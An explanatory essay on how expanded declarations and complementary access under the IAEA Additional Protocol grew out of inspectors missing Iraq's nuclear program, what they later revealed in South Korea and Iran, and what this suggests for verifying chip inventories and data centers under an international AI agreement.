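# Expanded Declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a Template for AI Agreements

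## What did nuclear inspectors miss in Iraq, and why does it bear on AI agreements?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement under which a state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information about its nuclear work, and lets inspectors into more places, than older inspection agreements required. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, uses reports, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The reports a state files under the Protocol, called its expanded declaration, cover research, buildings, equipment factories, exports, waste and future plans, much of which involves no nuclear material.

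IAEA member states wrote the Protocol after inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five member states give up nuclear weapons, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research center twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraqi scientists had worked toward a bomb in other buildings at the same center and in plants around the country that Iraq had never reported.

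An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) could fail in the same way. The parties could report only some of their chips and data centers, and inspectors could confirm those reports while forbidden work continued elsewhere. How much expanded declarations would help depends on what there is to declare.

### What an AI agreement would have to count

A current AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights until the output improves. After training, anyone who holds the weights can use the model on new tasks or copy them like any other file.

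Training and using AI models both require enormous amounts of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Compute means the amount of such calculation, or the capacity to do it. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use accelerators (AI chips), which do many operations in parallel, and install thousands of them in data centers with the necessary power and cooling. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used accelerator from the American company Nvidia, and a chip that performs twice as well counts as two.

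An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, would do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. So anyone who knows how many chips a country has and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on how much training took place there.

Without a count of a state's chips, outsiders have little evidence of whether it is training a forbidden model. A data center used for that training looks much like one that runs models for customers, and the finished weights fit on a few storage drives. A limit on training would therefore require states to report their chip inventories (the number of accelerators, by type and location), their data centers, and their frontier developers (the companies and institutes that train the most capable models). Inspectors would then have to check whether the reports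 were complete.

### Safeguards before 1991

The NPT requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1971 model text, INFCIRC/153, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The safeguards are meant to detect in good time any diversion of a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

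The main tool is bookkeeping. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", and for each area and period the accounts yield one figure:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should hold 520. If a physical inventory finds only 518, two kilograms are unaccounted for. That need not mean theft, because material sticks in pipes and scales are imprecise, so the IAEA must state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to within three kilograms, a gap of two is no cause for alarm, but a gap of 20 would need explaining. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts.

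Material accounting can only check nuclear material that somebody has recorded. Uranium that never appears in the opening stock or the receipts leaves no gap at the end, so a state could run a second, secret stream of it and all its accounts would still balance. Safeguards specialists distinguish between correctness (what the state declared is true) and completeness (it left nothing out). The opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 cover both, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy. But the detailed procedures, and the IAEA's habits in applying them, dealt almost entirely with correctness.

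Access was limited in the same way. On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", the places in a declared facility where the state and the IAEA had agreed that measurements would suffice. The reason was partly political, as the IAEA had agreed to request only the minimum information, protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering industry. There was also a technical argument, reasonable in 1971, that inspectors could monitor nuclear material alone because obtaining it is the hardest step toward a bomb.

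That argument led to several other limits. Full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough for fuel or enrichment, which left out mines and ore mills. States could have small quantities exempted. Factories that made nuclear equipment but held no nuclear material did not have to report anything. Under the usual side arrangements, a state did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went into it.

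### What Iraq built, and how inspectors found it

At the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a small fuel laboratory. These declared areas made up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the inspection team. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraqi scientists used other buildings there to separate plutonium, convert uranium into metal and several compounds, test enrichment equipment, and develop a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb.

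The core of the program was enrichment, which concentrates uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. It makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Iraq's largest effort used electromagnetic isotope separation. In this method, a magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than the rest, so it can be collected in a separate pocket. A plant at Tarmiya was meant to do this on a production scale, and Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. Some observers called the method obsolete because the United States had used it in its wartime bomb project and later abandoned it. Thorne disagrees, because modern computers and magnets had made it far more practical for a country that did not mind the expense.

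A second effort used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning rotors that separate the isotopes by weight. Iraq developed them at Rashdiya and was building a production plant at Al Furat. For this effort it relied on foreign suppliers, buying complete centrifuges, components and auxiliary equipment. It also bought special high-voltage power supplies for the electromagnetic plants.

Safeguards uncovered none of this. On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare everything usable for nuclear weapons and authorized the IAEA to inspect known and suspected sites. Iraq's first declaration denied having any such material. The first team of 35 people flew to Baghdad on 14 May and found bombed buildings that Iraqi crews had stripped of equipment. In one area, someone had done further damage after the bombing and scattered debris to hide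 traces.

The team's best clue came from Tarmiya. Iraq described the site as a transformer factory, but it had drawn a huge amount of power and contained rows of identical distribution cabinets. Veterans of the American wartime program studied the team's photographs. Reconnaissance pictures also showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs outside Tuwaitha right after the team left. The discs were magnets for the separators.

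The second team went looking for the equipment in June. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues followed by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July, facing a Security Council deadline, Iraq handed over a list in which it admitted to electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium, some of it from Niger and Portugal. Thorne says none of this uranium had been reported before, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that Iraq had properly declared its ore concentrate from those two countries. According to both accounts, Iraq had also secretly produced uranium of its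 own.

Even then, Iraq admitted only part of its program. According to a 1997 IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq continued to deny the purpose of its weapons plant at Al Atheer and the location of its centrifuge work. In September 1991, an intelligence tip led the sixth inspection team to two buildings in Baghdad full of program documents, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a parking lot for days to get the papers back. A 1995 IAEA report confirmed that Rashdiya was the centrifuge site.

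These discoveries show what Iraq had hidden, but not that inspectors could find as much in a state that had merely signed an agreement. The inspectors in Iraq had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and intelligence from other governments about where to look, and they faced an opponent in a hurry.

### The signs before the war

There had been some signs. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work at Tuwaitha, and at least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war. In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases but did not pass the evidence on to the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this may be because the purchases indicated that a program existed but not where it was, and the IAEA could act only on a specific location.

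INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA request a "special inspection" anywhere if its information is not adequate for its task. But by 1991 diplomats had come to see such a request as an accusation, to be made only with a compelling case, and the IAEA needed the requested access to build that case. Inspectors had no routine, low-key reason to ask what went on in the next building. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a briefing on Tarmiya a year earlier would have given the IAEA any plausible way to follow up.

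The IAEA also underused its existing powers. It did not systematically read open sources such as scientific journals, and it rarely used its right to go back and check plant designs. Part of the failure therefore came from how the IAEA worked, and new treaty text would not have fixed that part.

### First repairs, and North Korea

The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, began with steps that needed no new agreement. In February 1992 the Board of Governors, the IAEA's policy-making body, reaffirmed the right to special inspections, adding that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Under a new timetable adopted at the same meeting, states were to send preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build a plant, and a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction started. The questionnaire had previously been due 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

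Trade reporting was harder to agree on. In January 1992 the IAEA staff proposed that states report exports, imports and production of nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors verify the reports. Board members objected to the cost and doubted that checking equipment would work. Blix replied by asking what price they were prepared to pay for confidence. The scheme that emerged in early 1993 was voluntary and had no routine verification. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports of listed equipment. The Protocol later adopted these limits almost unchanged.

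During this debate, North Korea became a test case for special inspections. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples that inspectors wiped from its equipment indicated several operations. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two disguised structures that appeared to store radioactive waste. The waste might have shown how much plutonium the country had really made, but North Korea called the structures military sites and refused entry. In 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and the Board demanded one within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council.

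So the older system could detect a false declaration, at least when the suspect activity was at or next to declared plants, as in this case, but it could not secure access for inspectors. A 2002 IAEA booklet names Iraq and North Korea as the cases that showed verification must also look for what states have not declared.

South Africa set a more cooperative precedent in the same years. It had joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning its past weapons program. Inspectors asked about discrepancies in its nuclear material accounts and about a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, which was under a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six bombs. It then let inspectors visit any relevant site and interview former staff, which allowed the IAEA to conclude that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

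### Programme 93+2 and Committee 24

Late in 1993 the IAEA staff started a two-year study of how to strengthen safeguards, named Programme 93+2 after its starting year and length. They assessed the cost of the existing system, tested new techniques in the field in a dozen countries, and worked out what a fuller report by a state would contain. They sent the results to the Board in February 1995. The list under "Expanded Declaration" already included research at universities, the purpose of each building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, equipment manufacturers and plans for the fuel cycle. The next month the Board stated that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations.

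The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes how the staff divided the proposals into two parts in June 1995. Part 1 held the measures that the IAEA believed it could adopt under its existing authority, and Part 2 held those that needed new consent from states. The most important measure in Part 1 was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and a laboratory looks for telltale particles. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants, and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. Measures on the same subject could fall in different parts. For example, the IAEA could already ask about research inside a declared facility, but it needed new authority to ask for a list of equipment manufacturers. States might have allowed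 Part 2 measures voluntarily, but a government could withdraw that permission, and the staff wanted something more stable.

On 14 June 1996 the Board set up an open-ended committee to turn a staff draft into an agreed text. It was the Board's twenty-fourth committee, so it became known as Committee 24. Delegates from 61 states took part in its early sessions. The committee met in July and October 1996 and in January 1997, and finished on 4 April 1997. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, six years after the first team left for Baghdad.

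That was quick for a negotiation of this kind, and the circumstances were unusual. Rosenthal and colleagues credit steady American pressure. They cite the analyst Oliver Meier, who reports that Germany changed its position only after President Clinton personally called Chancellor Kohl. Iraq, defeated and isolated, had no influence on the outcome.

### From concealment to declaration

Most of the methods Iraq used to hide its program correspond to a provision in the 1997 Protocol or to an earlier Board decision. In the table, Annex I is the Protocol's list of manufacturing activities, and Annex II is its list of exported items.

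| What Iraq did | Gap in the older rules | Declaration written later |
|---|---|---|
| Ran secret laboratories at Tuwaitha beside inspected reactors | Routine access stopped at the strategic points | Description of every building on a nuclear site |
| Developed and tested centrifuges | States did not report research without nuclear material | Research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle |
| Machined magnet poles, ion sources and centrifuge rotors | The workshops held no nuclear material | Manufacturing activities in Annex I |
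| Bought centrifuge parts and conversion equipment abroad | Suppliers reported exports of nuclear material only | Exports of items in Annex II |
| Made over 100 tons of ore concentrate at Al Qaim and fed it to a secret conversion plant | Full accounting began at a later, purer stage | Mines, ore plants and stocks of less pure material |
| Used exempted material in experiments at Tuwaitha | Exempted material was outside inspection | Quantities, uses and locations of exempted material |
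| Brought plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat to an advanced stage of construction | Design information fell due 180 days before nuclear material arrived | Early design information (from 1992) and ten-year plans |

The Protocol's declarations don't perfectly match what inspectors missed in Iraq. The declaration on waste corresponds more closely to the disputed stores in North Korea than to anything in Iraq. The work on the bomb itself, which filled the documents from Baghdad, has no counterpart in the declarations because neither annex lists equipment for building weapons or "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses.

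A longer form makes it easier to expose a government that hides a factory, though it can't stop the government from leaving the factory out. Under the old rules, Iraq did not have to declare most of the buildings at Tuwaitha. To hide its work there under the Protocol, it would have had to describe each building falsely, on a site that inspectors visited twice a year and where they could have asked to see inside. A supplier's export report could also have contradicted Iraq's account of what it was building.

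An AI agreement based only on a chip inventory would repeat the 1971 safeguards design. Inspectors could match every declared accelerator to its serial number and still miss a second hall of chips on the same campus, because undeclared chips would not show up as missing from the inventory.

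## What must a state declare under the Additional Protocol, and how is it checked?

Article 2 of the Additional Protocol lists what a state must include in its expanded declaration. Many items concern the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining through enrichment and fuel making to waste treatment. Others concern sites, the areas around nuclear facilities. The state draws each site's boundary and describes every building inside it.

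The table follows the model text that the IAEA published in 1997. The 180 days run from the date the Protocol takes effect for the state, and each 15 May update covers the previous calendar year.

| Item | What the state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the government funds, authorizes, controls or commissions | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
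| 2.a.(ii) | Extra operating data from nuclear facilities that would make safeguards more effective or efficient | As the state and the IAEA agree |
| 2.a.(iii) | The use of each building on each site, with a map | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(iv) | The scale of work at each place that does Annex I manufacturing | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines, uranium and thorium concentration plants, their capacity and the national output | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
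| 2.a.(vi) | Larger stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and trade in them for non-nuclear use | Stocks: 180 days, then 15 May each year. Trade: 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(vii) | Quantities, uses and locations of exempted nuclear material | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
| 2.a.(viii) | Location and further processing of certain waste on which safeguards have ended | 180 days before further processing; changes of location by 15 May each year |
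| 2.a.(ix) | Each export of an Annex II item and, if the IAEA asks, confirmation of an import | Exports: 60 days after each quarter. Imports: 60 days after the request |
| 2.a.(x) | Approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
| 2.b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, on separating plutonium from used fuel, or on processing certain waste | 180 days, then 15 May each year |
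| 2.b.(ii) | Activities at places outside a site that the IAEA thinks may be linked to it | On request, "in a timely fashion" |
| 2.c | Clarification of anything in the declaration | On request, with no fixed deadline |

The article is brief, and delegates knew in 1997 that governments would need help with it. The IAEA's revised manual, *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), isn't binding, but almost every state that had submitted declarations before 2004 followed the earlier guidelines. Its sample forms are for an invented country, Ruritania, whose Protocol takes effect on 30 April 2001. Ruritania's first report covers exports and is due on 29 August, 60 days after the end of the quarter. The main package is due by 27 October and the first annual updates by 15 May 2002. If an update leaves out an earlier entry, the IAEA assumes the entry still holds.

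### What the reports are for, and how firm the duty is

The IAEA gives three purposes for this information. The first is to make a state's nuclear work transparent enough for the IAEA to confirm, with high confidence, that the state is neither hiding undeclared work inside its declared program nor using parts of that program for undeclared work. The second is to let analysts compare the information with other sources, such as evidence of purchases. The third is to help the IAEA plan inspections, both to check declared material and to look for anything undeclared.

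These purposes explain why the forms require more detail on some points than on others. A state need only describe a research project's work, aims and progress in general terms. But the address must be precise enough for analysts to see how the place relates to other declared places, and for the IAEA to announce exactly where it will visit.

A state "shall provide" the information listed in Article 2.a, but need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide what is listed in Article 2.b. The weaker wording applies to private research in which the government has no part, and to places outside a site when the IAEA asks about them. Rosenthal and colleagues discuss the split between government and private research in connection with constitutional and legal limits on what states could be obliged to report.

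In Ruritania, a private company is developing lasers to enrich uranium, and the government reports this under 2.b. A second laser project is also privately funded, but it takes place in a government laboratory, so the government reports it under 2.a. If the company's project were missing from the declaration, Ruritania could reply that it had made inquiries and not learned of the work, but it could not use that excuse for a project in its own laboratory.

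Private ownership alone does not weaken a state's duty to declare. The IAEA counts a government license as state involvement in research, and the state must report Annex I manufacturing no matter who owns the factory.

### One building in three declarations

Ruritania numbers its declarations and the entries in each, and a reference column links entries that concern the same thing. For example, entry 21 of declaration 3 is "3-21", and it describes building RA-18 on a nuclear research site called AEC-NRC.

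The site declaration describes RA-18 as a one-floor, 1,070-square-meter enrichment development center that also houses centrifuge manufacturing. A government laboratory, the Advanced Projects Agency, leases about a third of the space. The research declaration (2-1) also lists RA-18, as the place where the agency is studying whether a laser method for separating other isotopes could enrich uranium.

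The third mention is in the manufacturing declaration (5-1). Rotating Machines Inc. uses RA-18 to make centrifuge rotor tubes and to assemble centrifuges for a pilot enrichment plant on the same site. It can make about 200 a year and made 20 in the period covered.

If Ruritania had left out the laser study, its site declaration would still have shown the Advanced Projects Agency as a tenant, and an analyst could have asked what the agency was doing there. The analyst could also have noticed the omission from the ten-year plan, which schedules laboratory tests of the laser method for 2003 to 2006, depending on the study's results.

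If Ruritania left the workshop out of its manufacturing declaration, an analyst could ask where the pilot plant's centrifuges came from and, if they were imported, why no supplier had reported the export. If Ruritania left RA-18 out of its site declaration, the other two declarations would still give it as an address, and the analyst could ask why a building with a laser study and a centrifuge workshop was not listed.

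Analysts can also find questions when every entry is present. A workshop that has made 20 centrifuges but can make 200 a year has a lot of spare capacity. The 20 should match the number installed in the pilot plant, allowing for spares and failures. In the next site update (14-1), Ruritania reports that the Advanced Projects Agency has expanded its work and now leases half of RA-18. The sample research update for the same period has no new entry for the laser study in that building, so an analyst could ask what the extra space is for.

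The sample forms also contain a mismatch that the drafters may not have intended. Ruritania reports exporting 34 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and later reports another 21 tonnes, all made by United Carbon, Inc., in Centerville. But the only graphite producer in its manufacturing declaration is a different company in a different town. The forms show only example entries, and the graphite could have come from old stock. In a real declaration, though, the mismatch would be a good reason for the IAEA to write to the government.

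These checks work only if the state has left some related entry in place. A government that planned its omissions could call RA-18 a mechanical workshop, drop the laser study from both the research declaration and the ten-year plan, and leave out the pilot plant. The remaining entries would then agree with one another, and the IAEA would need evidence from outside the state's declarations to catch the omissions.

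### Trade reports, satellite images and questions

Other governments supply part of that evidence. When a state exports an Annex II item, it declares the name and address of the company that will use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. In the example, it asks Ruritania about 24 control rods that a foreign firm made for Ruritania's power reactor, and Ruritania confirms that they arrived on 1 November 2001. If they had not arrived, Ruritania would have had to answer "not received", and the IAEA would know that listed equipment had gone missing between two declared addresses.

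The 1997 text of this provision mistakenly had the importing state confirm information that it had itself provided about exports. A corrections sheet to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) changed this to information that another state had provided about exports to the importing state. The check still starts with the exporter's report, so if the supplier's government has not accepted the Protocol, or does not know about the sale, the IAEA may have no report to ask about.

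Analysts also use published material and satellite images. The IAEA says that by 1997 it routinely collected open-source information for safeguards, and that a new committee of senior staff reviewed the evaluation of each state. Under the 2004 guidelines, site maps should show the exact boundary, the scale and, if possible, coordinates, so that analysts can find each building on a satellite image.

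The boundary needs checking because a state could draw it to exclude a building it didn't want to declare. If a boundary looks odd, the IAEA recommends that the state explain it. Ruritania's research site once included three more buildings, where scientists studied how to exploit low-grade uranium ore. In a note attached to the declaration, Ruritania explains that it has sold the buildings to private companies, which consider their work highly proprietary but are willing to meet the IAEA.

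Under Article 2.b.(ii), the IAEA can also ask about places farther away. In the example, it asks about a building 2.4 kilometers south of the site, and Ruritania replies that the building is a private factory for precision machine tools. The reply gives inspectors a name, an owner and a stated use, which they can check.

The IAEA first raises most questions by letter. Article 2.c entitles it to ask for more detail on anything in a declaration, and it does so routinely. A good answer can make a visit unnecessary. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before requesting access. It can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond.

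### Complementary access

The Protocol calls its visits "complementary access". The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit and what inspectors plan to do. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. Officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

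The IAEA may not use these visits to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot simply work through the list entry by entry. What it needs in order to request a visit depends on the place:

- On a site, or at a declared mine, material store or waste location, it can choose places selectively to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. It does not need a specific suspicion.
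- At research locations and factories outside a site, it needs a question about the declaration or an inconsistency to resolve. If the state is unable to provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.
- At any other place, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples. Only if the results don't settle the matter can inspectors also look around and use radiation detectors there. A state that cannot provide access must try to help in another way, for example at a neighboring location.

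Because RA-18 is on a site, inspectors could ask to see it without giving Ruritania any evidence of wrongdoing. If Rotating Machines had rented a workshop in town instead, inspectors would need a question that the declarations had not answered before they could ask to see it.

Inspectors in RA-18 could look around, take samples, measure radiation and attach seals. The Protocol lists the examination of production and shipping records for factories outside a site, but not for places on one. To check the figure of 20 rotor tubes, inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on what they could see and on Ruritania's answers to further questions, unless both sides had agreed on another method.

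If a state still refuses access, the IAEA's Director General can call for a special inspection, which could require the Board's approval (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum for the US Congress). That procedure had failed in North Korea. The Protocol makes disputes less likely to get that far, because an ordinary request for access does not imply an accusation, but the Protocol gives the IAEA no means of forcing entry.

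### Protecting secrets

Ruritania has legitimate reasons to keep inspectors from seeing some of RA-18. Centrifuge designs could help another country make material for a bomb, and the private sponsor of the laser study may not want competitors to learn about it. Article 7 allows managed access, meaning agreed limits on what inspectors see. A state can ask for it to protect commercial secrets, information that could help others build weapons, or safety and physical security. The limits must still let the IAEA do what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present.

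The IAEA prefers to learn about such limits early. Ruritania has already declared that managed access may apply in parts of RA-18, and it said in its reply about the machine-tool factory that some equipment would have to be shrouded. Inspectors can count rotor tubes under covers, so shrouding would work well in a centrifuge workshop if they needed to know how many tubes it held. It would be a problem if they needed to know what kind of rotor the workshop was making. The agency and the state have to negotiate such cases, and a state with something to hide could try to use the talks to gain time.

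The written declarations also need protection, because a full set shows where a country makes sensitive equipment, who owns the factories and which new methods its scientists are trying. Article 15 requires the IAEA to have a "stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must cover document handling, staff employment terms and the procedure after a suspected breach. The Board must approve it and review it periodically. States can send their declarations by encrypted e-mail or diplomatic pouch.

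Committee 24 was concerned enough about leaks to draw the Board's attention to Article 15 in its final report. In March 1997 the Board had broadly endorsed the staff's confidentiality rules but asked for them to be strengthened. Governments that expect leaks have a reason to keep their declarations vague, which would leave analysts with less to compare.

### Why declarations need access behind them

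Declarations would have some value even without site visits, since analysts could compare them with suppliers' export reports. But a careful government could evade most such checks. A centrifuge workshop looks much like any other workshop from above. If Ruritania called RA-18 a machine shop and bought its parts from a supplier that did not report the sale, analysts in Vienna might suspect the entry was false but could not show it.

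The false entry is risky because inspectors might visit. Inspectors already at the reactor next door could enter RA-18 two hours after giving written notice. Ruritania would have to remove the centrifuge parts and clean the building in that time, while the inspectors were on the site. The risk is smaller where the notice period is 24 hours. Notice periods in an AI agreement would need to take into account that an operator can stop a forbidden training run much faster than a state can empty a workshop.

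Visits also depend on declarations. An inspector who finds 60 centrifuges in a building learns much more if the state has reported only 20. A declaration also gives the IAEA an ordinary reason to ask about the building, which it lacked at Tuwaitha. Declarations and visits are both weakest at a place that the state has never declared and that has no visible link to a declared site. The IAEA must first know where to look, and even then it can start only by asking for environmental samples.

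## What have expanded declarations revealed in practice?

Expanded declarations have helped expose hidden nuclear work, but seldom by themselves. The clearest success is South Korea, which disclosed a secret uranium enrichment experiment in its first declaration in 2004. Iran applied the Protocol for two periods, but the important discoveries there came from places it had not declared, which inspectors needed outside information to find.

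### South Korea's first declaration

South Korea signed the Protocol in 1999, but it did not take effect until 19 February 2004. By then the IAEA was interested in a laser center at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. Under the older agreement, it could request a visit but not require one. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea refused requests in December 2002 and April 2003. South Korea admitted inspectors a few weeks after the Protocol took effect, but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration. It also continued to insist that the laser research involved no nuclear material.

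On 23 August 2004, South Korea submitted its expanded declaration and admitted that an earlier claim was untrue. In early 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had vaporized uranium metal and used lasers to separate its isotopes. They started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent uranium-235 and the highest was 77 percent, while bombs typically use about 90 percent. The product contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium, but the experiment mattered because it tested a method for making bomb material.

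The government said it learned of the work only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* gives a similar account, in which KAERI told the science ministry in late June and had apparently thought the amount was small enough to conceal. South Korea told the IAEA that about 14 scientists took part and that only KAERI's president had authorized them.

South Korea's 1975 safeguards agreement already required it to report this uranium. The Protocol added a deadline for the government to report on its laboratories' research, and a ministry that must sign such a report has good reason to question its own scientists. South Korea had also agreed to let inspectors take samples after it submitted the declaration, and uranium traces on the equipment could have exposed a false one. The deadline and the prospect of sampling probably both contributed to the disclosure,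 and it's hard to separate their effects.

The August declaration was also incomplete. Three other unreported activities came to light in different ways:

| Activity | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | South Korea's first expanded declaration, after the IAEA had asked about the laser center |
| Production of about 154 kg of uranium metal, 1980s | Follow-up visits by inspectors |
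| Plutonium separation experiment, 1982 | Particles in environmental samples |
| Chemical enrichment experiment, 1979–1981 | An IAEA question based on open sources |

The plutonium case took the longest. In November 1997, the IAEA found two suspicious particles in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling hot cells was still a new technique, so the agency treated the result cautiously. When it raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not admit to any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first result. Its old accounts had listed the fuel as still inside the reactor after scientists had dissolved it.

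By 2004 some of the evidence was gone because South Korea had dismantled its three uranium metal laboratories ten years earlier, and the IAEA could not confirm how much metal they had made. Inspectors also learned that scientists had prepared for the laser experiment by running tests on depleted uranium that was exempt from normal safeguards.

On 26 November 2004, the Board concluded that the failure to report was a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrected reports, and said the case showed that the Protocol was useful. The Board did not refer the matter to the Security Council. This mild outcome gives other governments a reason to admit unreported work, although it also meant that South Korea faced few consequences for two decades of it.

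### Iran's two periods under the Protocol

The best-known discovery in Iran came from an exiled opposition group, not from a declaration. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran revealed that the country was building a large plant at Natanz, which turned out to be for uranium enrichment. Iran had no Protocol at the time, and because it still followed the old timetable for design information, it did not yet have to report the plant. The Protocol would have required Iran to include Natanz in its ten-year plans and to declare the workshops making the centrifuges, but Iran could have omitted both.

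Under pressure after this disclosure, Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, when it stopped after the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. It applied the Protocol again from 16 January 2016, as part of a nuclear deal with six major powers. It stopped on 23 February 2021 under an Iranian law passed after the United States had left the deal. Iran never ratified the Protocol, which made it easier to stop.

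The second period produced the more important evidence about undeclared places. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared material from it with the IAEA. Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, and inspectors took samples there in 2019. In early 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two more places, but Iran did not agree until 26 August. Crisis Group records that inspectors then used complementary access to take samples at one of them and were due to visit the other later in September.

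The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA judged that all three had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The Protocol's main contribution was to give inspectors a right to follow up leads from other sources.

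The political response took much longer. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had cooperated poorly since 2019 over undeclared locations. The Board held off on reporting the finding to the Security Council at that meeting and at four later ones, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported the finding in September 2026, six years after the 2020 visits.

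### What inspectors lost

After Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants. By June 2025 they had verified nearly all of its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. But according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had provided no updated expanded declarations since 2021 and the IAEA had made no complementary access visits. Inspectors had also lost access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, which they had monitored under the nuclear deal, so the IAEA could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors could therefore check known plants far better than they could look for a new one.

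Iran also stopped giving early notice of new plants, so the IAEA received no early designs for reactors that Iran had announced publicly. The agency says that without the Protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

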